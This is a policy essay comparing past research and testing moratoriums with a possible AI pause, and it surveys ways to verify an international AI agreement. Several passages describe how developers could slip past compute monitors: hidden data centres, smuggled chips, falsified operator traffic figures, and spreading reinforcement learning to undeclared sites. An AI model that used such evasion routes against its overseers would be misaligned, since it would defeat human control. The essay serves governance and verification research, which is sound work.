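Recombinant DNA is made by joining genetic material from different organisms. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University, planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The biologist Robert Pollack warned that the altered bacteria might spread cancer-causing genes among people, and Mertz dropped the experiment.

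This first pause covered only one laboratory, and other laboratories soon moved ahead. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes how another of Berg's students, John Morrow, worked with Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who ran their own laboratories. By October 1973 they had copied frog DNA inside bacteria. Morrow had suggested frog DNA because it seemed much less likely to raise safety concerns. Berg learned of the work only when it was complete, and was upset that his group had lost its claim to be first.

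Morrow's success suggested that bacteria could copy genes from almost any species, including dangerous ones. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter to *Science*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists throughout the world to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would attach DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The eleven signatories admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They wanted scientists to wait until someone had evaluated the hazards or found ways to stop the molecules from spreading, and they called for an international meeting early the next year.

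Nobody inspected laboratories for compliance. Even so, the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as universally observed. This is plausible for open academic research, since a scientist could hardly publish a forbidden experiment without colleagues noticing, but we cannot know whether it was true of secret work. In the early 1970s the Soviet Union was setting up a large programme to use genetic engineering in biological weapons, and Western governments learned its true size only after the director of one of its institutes defected in 1989.

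The international meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) reported that most of the work could resume if containment matched the estimated risk. This was possible partly because participants realised they could engineer bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory, which might make the experiments safer by many orders of magnitude. They kept a few experiments on hold, including those with DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

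The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most American research on recombinant DNA, issued detailed guidelines in July 1976. Some experiments required bacteria so weak that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the lab, and the riskiest experiments required airlocks and protective clothing. NIH could withhold funding from anyone who broke the rules. Members of Congress proposed laws, but none passed. In Europe, a committee of molecular biologists left each country to choose between the American and British guidelines, according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*.

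Commercial interests put pressure on these arrangements from the start. In November 1974, during the moratorium, Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique on behalf of Cohen and Boyer, who had both signed the letter. Boyer co-founded the company Genentech in 1976. In early 1977, a researcher working on the rat insulin gene at the University of California, San Francisco, used a piece of bacterial DNA that NIH had not yet certified. Yi recounts that the group discovered the breach on 4 February but kept working with the results before destroying them. The university investigated only after rumours had spread. Genentech legally avoided the guidelines by building an artificial insulin gene, which the guidelines did not cover.

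None of this led to a disaster, because the danger turned out to be small. NIH began to relax its guidelines in late 1978.

### Two pauses on influenza research

The H5N1 bird flu virus has killed about half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spreads between people. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, created versions that could spread between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. That December the US government asked the journals *Nature* and *Science* to publish only the teams' main conclusions, as Scientific American's *Scientists Call for 60-Day Suspension of Mutant Flu Research* (2012) reported.

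A month later, Fouchier, Kawaoka and other influenza researchers from around the world announced a voluntary 60-day pause. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Flu researchers pause for thought* (2012), it covered research leading to H5N1 viruses that spread more easily among mammals. As in 1974, nobody checked compliance. Michael Osterholm, a member of the US government's biosecurity board, welcomed the pause but said in CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* that it was overambitious to expect an international plan within 60 days.

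Osterholm was right. The researchers extended the pause while governments reviewed their safety rules and reached different conclusions. Canada's public health agency required the highest level of containment for H5N1 viruses that could spread efficiently between people. Dutch advisers thought the next level down, with some enhancements, was still enough for Fouchier's laboratory. In October 2012, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka argued in *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended* that scientists with their own government's approval should resume their research.

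In January 2013, Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues declared the pause over in *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu*, explaining that its aims had been met in some countries and nearly met in others. Two of them had led the experiments that prompted it. The pause was planned for 60 days but lasted a year, and some countries still had no rules when it ended.

The US government itself imposed the next pause, on gain-of-function research. In this research, scientists give a pathogen new or stronger abilities, often to learn what natural evolution might produce. From 17 October 2014, the government released no new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible among mammals. It attributed the decision to accidents in its own laboratories that year (U.S. Government, 2014).

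Officials knew which projects they were funding, and NIH initially identified 18 that might be affected. But officials relied on the scientists to help judge whether each experiment fell within the definition. They stopped work under government contracts, but the pause was voluntary for researchers who already had grants. Agency heads could also make exceptions for urgent work on public health or national security.

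Unlike the influenza researchers, the U.S. Government (2014) said at the start that its pause would last until it adopted a new policy on funding gain-of-function research. Officials expected this to take about nine months, but it took 38. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) replaced the pause with a review of each risky proposal before funding. According to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*, NIH's director, Francis Collins, didn't consider this a significant shift, because the agency had kept funding some gain-of-function experiments throughout.

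President Trump ordered a new suspension in May 2025, and the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) followed it with a prohibition in July 2026. Federal agencies may no longer fund research that is likely to make any biological agent more dangerous in one of seven ways and could seriously harm society. A new review body may audit up to a quarter of researchers' declarations that their work does not pose these dangers, and researchers who fail to report dangerous work can lose federal funding for up to five years. Bhattacharya (2026), in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, called the policy the first explicit prohibition of its kind. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the policy would make future outbreaks harder to fight, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down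 ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

A ban eventually followed the gain-of-function pause, but only after a pandemic and two changes of president. Later politics probably contributed more to the ban than the deliberations of 2014 to 2017 did. The ban doesn't cover private research, and extending it to do so would require new legislation.

### Nuclear tests

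Nuclear testing became a public issue in the 1950s because of radioactive fallout, especially after an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954 contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. In August 1958, experts from both sides of the Cold War concluded that about 170 monitoring stations on land and some ships could detect most explosions above five kilotons. President Eisenhower then offered to stop American tests for a year from the opening of treaty talks on 31 October. He would extend the suspension a year at a time if inspections were working and arms control was making progress.

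The United States carried out 37 tests in the seven weeks before the deadline. Britain stopped at the same time, and the Soviet Union stopped after two more tests in early November. The three governments had signed no agreement, and with no inspectors, each relied on its own instruments to detect the others' explosions. They also hadn't agreed exactly what counted as a test. American scientists secretly carried out a few dozen experiments that released tiny amounts of nuclear energy, on the view that these were too small to count.

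The talks stalled over underground explosions, which can look like small earthquakes on a seismograph. American scientists also calculated that a bomb exploded in a large cavity might produce a signal hundreds of times weaker than usual. The United States therefore wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites, but the Soviet Union regarded such visits as spying.

At the end of 1959, Eisenhower announced that the United States was free to resume testing but would give notice first. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, promised not to resume unless the Western powers did. In February 1960 France, which had never joined the moratorium, exploded its first bomb. The Soviet Union announced on 30 August 1961 that it would resume testing, and did so two days later. It conducted more than 50 tests in about two months, including the largest explosion ever made. The Americans carried out an underground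 test within about two weeks but needed until April 1962 to begin a new atmospheric series. President Kennedy concluded that the United States should never again offer a moratorium without inspections.

However, a treaty followed only two years after the collapse. By early 1963 the United States wanted at least seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union would accept only two or three. That summer negotiators left out underground tests and banned only those in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect without entering the other's territory. They finished in less than two weeks, partly because the United States and Britain had already proposed a draft partial ban in 1962. The Cuban missile crisis had also given both leaders a strong reason to want an agreement.

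The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty greatly reduced fallout but did not end the development of nuclear weapons. More than two thirds of the roughly 2,000 nuclear tests in history took place after 1963, most of them underground. France and China did not sign and went on testing in the atmosphere for years.

### Comparing the cases

| | Recombinant DNA | H5N1 | Gain of function | Nuclear tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
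| Who had to stop | Molecular biologists worldwide | A small number of influenza laboratories | Projects with US government funding | Three governments |
| Value of the work | Scientific, with commercial promise | Scientific and medical | Scientific and medical | Military |
| How a breach would come to light | Colleagues and publications | Colleagues and publications | Funders' records | Instruments abroad, except for small underground tests |
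| End condition at the start | Evaluation of the hazards, or good containment | 60 days | A new federal policy | None agreed jointly; the US offered one year, with extensions |
| Actual length | 7 months for most of the work | 12 months | 38 months | 34 months |
| What came next | Safety guidelines | National rules, where they existed | Case-by-case review, then a funding ban | Renewed testing, then a partial ban |

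Four famous cases are useful for testing sweeping claims about what a pause can or cannot do, but they cannot establish a general rule. They differ from one another in many ways at once, and they leave out the times when people considered a pause and decided against it.

In the three cases with a planned length, the pause lasted about three to six times longer than planned, which counts against the claim that a pause is bound to fall apart early. In the two influenza pauses, the replacement rules took longer to write than anyone expected, and researchers or officials preferred waiting to resuming without them. This is encouraging for people who fear that governments would restart AI development at the first opportunity. But if a four-month American pause on AI lasted three times as long as planned, it would take a year, roughly the time the AI Futures Project thinks China would need to catch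 up.

The cases also suggest that a pause can be hard to keep even when few parties are involved. The nuclear moratorium had only three, yet it was the only one of the four that ended with a party suddenly resuming on a large scale. Each government feared that the others would gain a military advantage, and one of them was able to prepare a test series in secret while the talks continued. Biologists also competed, but a laboratory that fell behind lost only a publication or a patent.

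Agreeing on an end condition at the start did not make the end predictable. The gain-of-function pause had the clearest condition of the four and lasted the longest. That condition was procedural, so officials could meet it by publishing a policy even though scientists still disagreed about the danger. The biologists of 1974 chose a condition about the hazard itself, and they could meet most of it within seven months because weakened bacteria offered a way to contain the experiments.

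### Which comparisons hold for AI

AI is closest to the nuclear case in the number of parties involved. A handful of companies, nearly all in the United States and China, develop the most capable models, so a pause could begin with few signatories. It could also fail in the same way, if one party prepared in secret or a country outside the agreement went ahead as France did. New entrants are more likely in AI than in nuclear weapons because some developers publish their model weights.

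Berg's experience in 1971 is a closer parallel for an AI company that pauses alone. His laboratory stopped one experiment, and within about two years outsiders had developed the technique with help from one of his students. The company could similarly lose its lead and its researchers to less cautious rivals.

NIH could enforce its guidelines for biology research without a new law because most American laboratories depended on its grants. AI companies get their money from investors and customers, so withholding grants would not give a government the same control over them. The nearest substitute is control over advanced chips, but it is weaker because a laboratory has to renew its grant every few years, while a company can keep using the chips it already owns.

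Barnett and Scher acknowledge that no historical analogy is perfect. Countries gave up little in the short term by restricting the technologies usually cited, whereas AI will probably bring large economic and military gains before its development has to stop. The history of recombinant DNA supports their concern. When the Asilomar participants met, the technique had no practical application. Two years later, when using it to make insulin seemed achievable, scientists were breaking the guidelines or designing experiments to avoid them.

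The moratorium on nuclear testing is a partial counterexample. Governments gave up tests of great military value for nearly three years, but they kept the weapons they had already tested. An AI pause would require a comparable sacrifice if companies gave up improvements but could keep selling their existing models. Withdrawing models that businesses already rely on would be much harder, and none of the four cases shows whether governments could do it.

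Barnett and Scher's other reservation is that dangerous AI work is hard to tell from harmless work. A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere has no innocent explanation and spreads debris across borders. A forbidden training run in a busy data centre is harder to identify, like a small underground test that could be mistaken for an earthquake. Biologists could rely on colleagues and journals to reveal a breach, but AI companies keep much of their research secret.

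Recombinant DNA is perhaps the most reassuring precedent for sceptics about AI risk, because leading experts raised an alarm and the danger proved minimal. Experts can overestimate a new hazard. However, gain-of-function research began with a similar alarm, and scientists still disagree about it more than a decade later. The recombinant DNA researchers could also test weakened bacteria on a small scale before relying on them to contain the research. AI researchers have no containment of comparable strength, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

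Governments could get around the problem of detection by banning only what each side can see for itself, as the 1963 test ban treaty did. For AI, that might mean banning very large training runs in known data centres while allowing smaller experiments and work on existing models. Rival governments could probably agree on such a ban much sooner than on a complete one. But after 1963 the nuclear powers moved their tests underground and kept improving their weapons, and AI developers would have the same reason to shift their efforts to whatever the agreement still allowed.

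## From a pause to a lasting agreement

The negotiators of the 1963 nuclear test ban limited it to tests that each side could detect from outside. A lasting halt to AI development would have to cover work that outsiders cannot see, so governments would need to spend the pause developing ways to check it. They would have to locate AI chips, register and inspect the data centres that hold them, and check what the chips are being used for. They would also have to protect model weights and research secrets, agree on which activities to prohibit, and decide how to investigate and respond to suspected violations.

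*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes forbidden work inside declared data centres from undeclared data centres. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements and finds that they focus mostly on declared sites, although hidden ones are the harder problem.

### Finding the chips

MIRI recommends tracking chips rather than data centres, because many data centres never train AI and only a few companies can make the chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all the advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and one Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print the finest circuits. Governments could therefore track each new chip from the factory to its installation, or stop production if tracking failed.

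The chips already in use are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace much of the rest, which would leave about a million chips with no known owner. Investigators who know who owns a chip may still not know where it is. Epoch AI looked only for large sites, and those it identified hold 15% of the chips.

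Researchers usually measure a site's size in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a fairly small building. A program that the AI researcher Joshua Clymer built to recognise data centres in satellite images found every one in its sample above 10 megawatts but missed all four below that size. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling units look like those of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100-equivalents fit in a 12-metre container.

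These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide computing sites. If a government is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think sites near the upper end would be difficult to conceal. They caution that the 10,000 figure rests on a single public analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, sets a timetable for registering existing chips. It would also ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations. The table's last column shows how long the smallest cluster in each group would take to do a run of that size.

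| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Deadline for registration | Time to reach 10²⁴ calculations |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
| Above 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days |
| Above 100 | Day 100 | 117 days |
| Above 16 | Year 2 | 2 years |

The deadlines closely match the times in the last column, so the smallest clusters would have barely enough time to finish a forbidden run before authorities had to register them. Larger clusters in the same group would have time to spare. One with 5,000 H100-equivalents could finish in less than three days, a week before its deadline.

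The timetable also assumes that governments start early. Scher and colleagues want authorities to be monitoring all clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents before the agreement takes effect. They estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, and these would not appear in Chinese sales records. Inspectors might have to visit aluminium smelters, which use enough electricity to hide a data centre's consumption.

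### Registering and inspecting data centres

The draft would let owners keep their chips but require them to put any group of more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, in a monitored facility. Large data centres could stay where they are if inspectors can secure them. Owners of clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents would move their chips to a shared site. On the first day, officials would go to the major data centres to stop anyone from carrying chips out.

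Governments could make this easier by buying chips or subsidising electricity at the monitored sites. They could also buy broken chips and destroy them, so that nobody repairs them for use elsewhere.

### Checking that nothing is trained

The simplest way to make sure a data centre is not training a model is to switch it off. Inference-only verification would let companies keep running existing models for their customers while inspectors check that nobody is training new ones.

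One method relies on chips communicating much more during pre-training than during inference. In pre-training, many copies of the model work in parallel and constantly exchange large sets of adjustments, while in inference each copy mainly receives requests and sends back answers. Inspectors could limit traffic between groups of chips to a level that is enough for inference but far too low for ordinary training.

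*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) tested this on four chips in two machines. Training sent 2 to 3 gigabytes per second between the machines, while answering text requests sent about 10 kilobytes. Image generation peaked at around 700 kilobytes, still below the proposed limit of 1 megabyte. The paper also tested DiLoCo, a training method that exchanges updates much less often. DiLoCo cut total traffic about a hundredfold, but each exchange still produced a burst large enough to set off the alarm.

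The prototype took little money or labour to build, but it relies on traffic figures from the operator's own machines, which the operator could easily falsify. A serious agreement would need devices that the operator cannot alter. Tests on four chips also reveal little about a data centre with 100,000.

Reinforcement learning is a more basic problem, because it consists largely of running the model and scoring the results. In *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* (Clymer, 2026), Clymer argues that a developer might do most of this work in declared data centres and the rest at a hidden site. Limits on traffic alone might then hardly slow training. Clymer thinks that any one of three stricter checks would probably make training impractical with current algorithms:

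- Inspectors account for more than 95% of the chips' work or memory, which leaves little room for anything undeclared.
- They erase the chips' memory every few minutes, so that a secretly updated model cannot accumulate.
- They rerun a sample of the outputs so precisely that less than 0.01% of the traffic could carry hidden data.

None of these was ready when Clymer wrote. Rerunning outputs left about 1% of the traffic open to misuse, a hundred times too much. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* estimated that provably erasing one current server would take about 24 hours, or 43 minutes without its disks. After further discussions, Clymer added that the checks on memory and outputs were probably feasible at short notice and that somebody would probably build prototypes within months.

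To rerun outputs, inspectors need a record that the operator cannot change. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes attaching devices to every cable that carries data in or out of an AI cluster. Each device computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. Inspectors can later demand the original data, check it against the hash and repeat the calculation. Two rival governments would probably not trust the same computer to do this. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), each side therefore supplies its own machines and the two sides compare results.

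### An example inspection

Suppose a company declares a data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents and says it runs only existing models. Inspectors first compare its list of chips with the manufacturers' sales records, then choose racks at random and check the serial numbers. If 1% of the listed chips are missing, 300 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. They also read the electricity meter, which should show about 100 megawatts at full load.

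Next, inspectors check the outputs. *If you can't trust then verify* describes a system in which inspectors pick thousands of outputs a day and the operator must supply the data needed to reproduce them. Suppose inspectors choose 5,000 a day at random, and 0.01% of all outputs did not come from the declared model. If outputs from the declared model always match when rerun, the inspectors have a 39% chance of catching at least one that didn't come from it on the first day, and a 97% chance within a week.

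Even honest outputs do not always match when they are rerun, because small differences in timing and hardware can change a model's answer. If 1% of them fail to match, inspectors would see about 50 false alarms a day and one real violation every two days. After a year, they would have about 180 violations among more than 18,000 false alarms, too few to distinguish easily from ordinary variation. Making the reruns more exact would help far more than auditing more outputs.

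Now suppose the company passes every test but also has 10,000 smuggled H100s in a warehouse. The inspectors have learned nothing about the warehouse, where a run of 10²⁴ calculations would take little more than a day. Sales records can show that some chips are missing. If manufacturers sold a million chips to a country and owners declare 950,000, inspectors know that 50,000 are unaccounted for, but not where they are or how many have broken. Chips smuggled in from another country would be missing from that country's total instead. Clymer notes that intelligence agencies have historically estimated hidden stocks of weapons such as tanks and warheads with a median error of about 15%.

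### Securing weights and research secrets

During the pause, companies also have to protect the models they already have. If someone steals or publishes the weights of a dangerous model, inspectors would have to control every computer capable of running it. Limits on outgoing network traffic also help by slowing theft. Copying out one terabyte of weights takes 12 days at 1 megabyte per second and nearly four months at 100 kilobytes per second, though someone could still carry them out on a disk.

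Research secrets are harder to protect, because the idea behind a better algorithm may fit on a page. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis that found researchers had developed about half of the algorithmic innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100s provide. Anyone who learned such secrets could continue the work at a site too small for a satellite to find.

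Inspections could leak secrets. *If you can't trust then verify* describes a system in which the inspectors' computer has access to all data that leaves the building, including customers' data. Before allowing the computer in, operators would need proof that it passes on only hashes.

### Agreeing on what to prohibit

A limit on the size of training runs becomes less effective as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, training that needs 10,000 H100-equivalents today would need 100 in about four years. The first requires a site large enough to recognise by satellite, while the second would fit in a container. If restrictions on research slowed the improvement to 20% a year, the same reduction would take about 25 years.

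For this reason the draft would also prohibit research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or makes the agreement harder to verify. Its drafters acknowledge that banning research is controversial and normally a bad idea. They want the ban narrow enough to allow specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

Scher lists 28 measures that could help enforce such a ban. They include interviews, rewards for whistleblowers, AI systems that review a company's code, and auditors stationed inside companies, just as the US has stationed inspectors at nuclear power plants since 1978. Perhaps tens of thousands of people can contribute to frontier research, which is few enough for such methods to be practical. Scher guesses that a credible ban would cut the effort spent on this research to 1–10% of its earlier level.

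AI systems make that estimate less reassuring. Scher expects them to be doing a substantial share of AI research by the time an agreement takes effect, and copies of a model are easier to hide than people. Governments could monitor AI systems more closely than human researchers, and with fewer legal and moral objections, but only if they knew where the systems were running.

Negotiators should settle the rules and the methods of checking them at the same time. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* predicts that what the United States and China can verify will largely determine which rules they discuss. It also warns that aggregate figures, such as the share of chips used for training, are probably too coarse to expose secret development.

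### Investigating a suspected violation

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a useful model because it lets members demand an inspection of any facility in another member state at short notice, and the host cannot refuse. However, no country has used this right, so nobody knows how well it would work between hostile powers. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve searches.

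AMC Insights (2026), from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University, recommends that the inspectors work for a new organisation, modelled on the one that enforces the chemical weapons ban, rather than for the IAEA. It warns that the chemical inspectorate loses expertise because its staff can stay for only seven years. It also warns that, while the chemical inspectorate's procedures from 1997 still largely work, those for AI would need continual revision because capabilities change every 6 to 24 months.

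Governments also need a rule for the period between suspecting a violation and proving it. Under the draft, operators of declared sites must switch off any chips that inspectors cannot verify, and inspectors confirm that the chips stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten consider shutdown reliable even where other monitoring fails. If the accusation turns out to be false, the owner has lost some revenue but the agreement survives. Suspected hidden sites are harder to handle because inspectors have to get inside before anyone can remove the chips.

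### Which measures are ready

Of the 35 measures that Barnett and colleagues graded in July 2025, 15 faced no technical obstacle, 12 needed significant work and 8 had no working prototype. The table gives the ratings most relevant to a pause, along with findings from later research.

| Measure | Rating in 2025 | Evidence from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking chip shipments | Ready | Works for new chips; about a million existing ones may have no known owner |
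| Periodic inspection of data centres | Ready | No new obstacle at declared sites |
| Moving chips into declared data centres | Partly ready | Hidden sites of 10,000 or more remain possible |
| Monitoring or restricting use at the data centre | Ready | Shutdown is ready; telling training from inference is only partly ready |
| Monitoring use through software | Not yet workable | A prototype exists, but operators could falsify its reports |
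| Chips that enforce rules on their own use | Not yet workable | External devices might make a first agreement possible without them |
| Security of weights and research secrets | Partly ready | Limits on traffic help protect weights but not ideas |
| Monitoring of AI research | Partly ready | Scher lists 28 measures, some of which need more development |
| Whistleblower channels | Ready | Financial rewards have a precedent in US securities law |

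The 2025 rating for monitoring and restricting use at the data centre now looks too favourable. It covered both simple measures, such as a switch that cuts the power, and methods of working out what the chips are doing. Clymer's analysis shows that these methods may miss reinforcement learning. Research on external devices has improved their prospects, because governments may no longer have to wait for a new generation of chips.

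### Three ways to reach an agreement

Barnett and colleagues designed their "Last-minute Wake-up" plan for a world in which leaders do little until AI is very advanced and has caused substantial harm. Governments first contain the emergency, then begin to monitor compute worldwide and strictly limit training. They also ban research that would improve AI algorithms and stop companies from publishing the most capable models. If existing models are dangerous, governments restrict post-training and inference as well. How much AI people can keep using depends on how much verification is ready.

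*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty that governments would sign before an emergency. Developers could exceed a set amount of compute only under strict oversight, with audits of their models, security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes would supervise the audits and could order a pause if it judged the risks unacceptable. Governments would not have to agree on a halt today, but they would have to accept in advance that foreign experts could stop their leading companies. The experts would also have to recognise the danger in time.

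An appendix to MIRI's draft agreement describes a more gradual route in six stages, which the drafters call a hypothetical path rather than a recommendation.

1. The United States and China issue a joint declaration on responsible AI. They promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and start tracking chips and developing verification methods.
2. They set up secure communication channels, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential systems and data centres, and announce large training runs in advance.
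3. They negotiate limits on training and research, and test methods of checking how chips are used.
4. The full agreement takes effect and other countries join.
5. Researchers and governments work on the problems they need to solve before anyone builds superintelligence.
6. The world puts the solutions into practice.

| Plan | What starts it | What triggers the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Last-minute Wake-up | An emergency | Containment of the danger, followed by monitoring of compute |
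| Conditional treaty | Signature by governments | An official finding that the risks are unacceptable, which leads to a pause |
| MIRI's six stages | A joint US-Chinese declaration | More political will; the draft sets no formal trigger |

The six stages have no triggers, which makes them flexible but also lets governments stay at an early stage indefinitely. The communication channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026 belongs to the second stage. The two countries could make further progress more likely by setting dates for the steps, for example by agreeing to test inspections at one data centre in each country within six months.

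### What cannot wait

Governments should first make the decisions that would be hardest to correct later. If they set a training limit too low, they can raise it, but they cannot recall published weights. They should therefore restrict the release of dangerous models before they negotiate the details of a treaty. They should also record where AI chips are, since every month of unrecorded sales leaves inspectors with more chips to find.

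Work on verification devices also has to start early because they take a long time to build. Other urgent steps mainly require restraint. Governments can agree not to build secret data centres, and can discourage research into training AI across many small, scattered sites. Scher and colleagues think large secret state facilities probably do not exist yet, but expect governments to become more interested in them as they recognise AI's strategic importance.

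The exact size of permitted training runs can wait, because the draft allows a technical body to revise it. Three other tasks can also wait: registering clusters with fewer than 100 H100-equivalents, perfecting chips that enforce rules themselves, and deciding which countries eventually join the governing council.

A badly designed pause could make these problems worse. If governments announced it months before they began counting chips, owners would have time to move or hide them. If the pause restricted only large data centres, developers would have a reason to spread their chips across small ones and improve methods for training across many sites. If it stopped training but not research, a dangerous project might need so few chips after a few years that no inspectorate could find it. Governments would then have to choose between monitoring ordinary computers and giving up the moratorium.

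Stopping chip production could prevent part of this. Barnett and colleagues suggest it as a separate plan, because dozens of large, fragile factories are much easier to watch than thousands of data centres. In July 2025 they expected AI compute to grow tenfold within two years. A production stop would keep that total from rising but leave existing chips in use, so it would be most effective early.

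### Whether there is enough time

A pause by the United States alone could last about a year, which is also roughly how long Clymer estimates it would take to install the stricter checks on inference. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, concludes more cautiously that governments could verify rules for data centres "within a few years" if they made a serious effort. The devices also raise unanswered engineering questions. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya asks whether manufacturers could make them fast enough and calls for a demonstration on existing equipment.

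So the work does not fit into a one-year pause if nothing has been prepared beforehand, but it might if the devices already worked and both governments had practised inspections. Money is a smaller obstacle. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* summarises a proposal in which the AI Futures Project estimates that the initial verification hardware would cost a few billion dollars and that each new data centre would cost 0.1% to 1% more.

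The two governments could begin a joint pause before this equipment is ready by switching off the chips they cannot verify, then letting data centres reopen as inspectors become able to check them. This would be very expensive at first, but each company would have a strong reason to help the inspectors finish. It would also be safer than letting every data centre run on the promise that verification would come later.

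More time is less likely to solve the problem of hidden chips. The AI Futures Project estimates that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that governments could declare, but the remaining 1% of the 20.2 million chips would still be about 200,000. The group argues that a secret project with smuggled chips could not keep pace with open projects, but its plan allows the open projects to continue. Under a moratorium they would have stopped, so a secret project could take the lead even if it progressed slowly.

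## The long-term moratorium

Governments can manage a short pause with temporary measures, such as switching off every chip that inspectors cannot check. A long-term moratorium has to work for years or decades, through elections, international crises and unforeseen improvements in AI methods. MIRI's 2025 draft agreement sets out detailed rules for such a moratorium.

### The permanent rules in MIRI's draft

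The draft sorts training runs by the total number of calculations they use.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² calculations | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval in advance, then monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Above 10²³, on a model that existed before the agreement | Banned |

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they limit training compute instead. Their ban starts slightly below the scale of leading open models in 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ calculations to train. The last row of the table covers existing models. Between 50 and 100 had passed 10²⁴ calculations by mid-2025, and developers had published the weights of many of them. Governments cannot stop people from running those models, but they could stop anyone from improving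 them much.

A developer planning a run in the middle band would have to submit its training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only methods on an approved list. The authorities could exempt projects they considered safe, such as self-driving cars or medical technology, even above 10²⁴.

Groups of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to stay in monitored facilities. Factories could keep making AI chips as long as every chip went to such a facility, and the authorities could cap annual output to prevent stockpiling. The rules for trading chip-making equipment would be stricter than those for chips, because a chip lasts only a few years while a factory can supply a country for much longer.

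The restrictions on research would cover better training methods for general-purpose AI, training spread over many sites, chip design and chip manufacturing. Officials would decide which of this research to monitor and which to ban. Members could not fund, publish or teach banned research. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain legal.

People could also keep using existing AI models. They would therefore give up much less under the agreement, but this provision rests on the drafters' judgement in August 2025 that those models could not do much to advance AI research. That judgement is now out of date. By November 2026, METR was guessing that AI accounted for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. Governments signing the agreement today would probably have to restrict what the best existing models may be used for, which is much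 harder to check than whether anyone is training a new one.

An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. The director of a technical body beneath it could change the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. Requiring consensus protects both powers, but it also lets either government block short-notice inspections of suspected sites on its own territory, because the Council must approve them. The draft partly compensates by giving both countries all of the technical body's information and letting each gather its own intelligence.

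Enforcement would start with sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, a member could sabotage a forbidden project with a cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its data centre, even in a country that never joined. The attacker would have to publish its reasons and say what would make it stop, and other members would promise not to retaliate. The agreement would have no end date. A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment within that time. The drafters acknowledge that this requirement goes beyond the withdrawal terms they found in past treaties.

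### Other ways to write a ban

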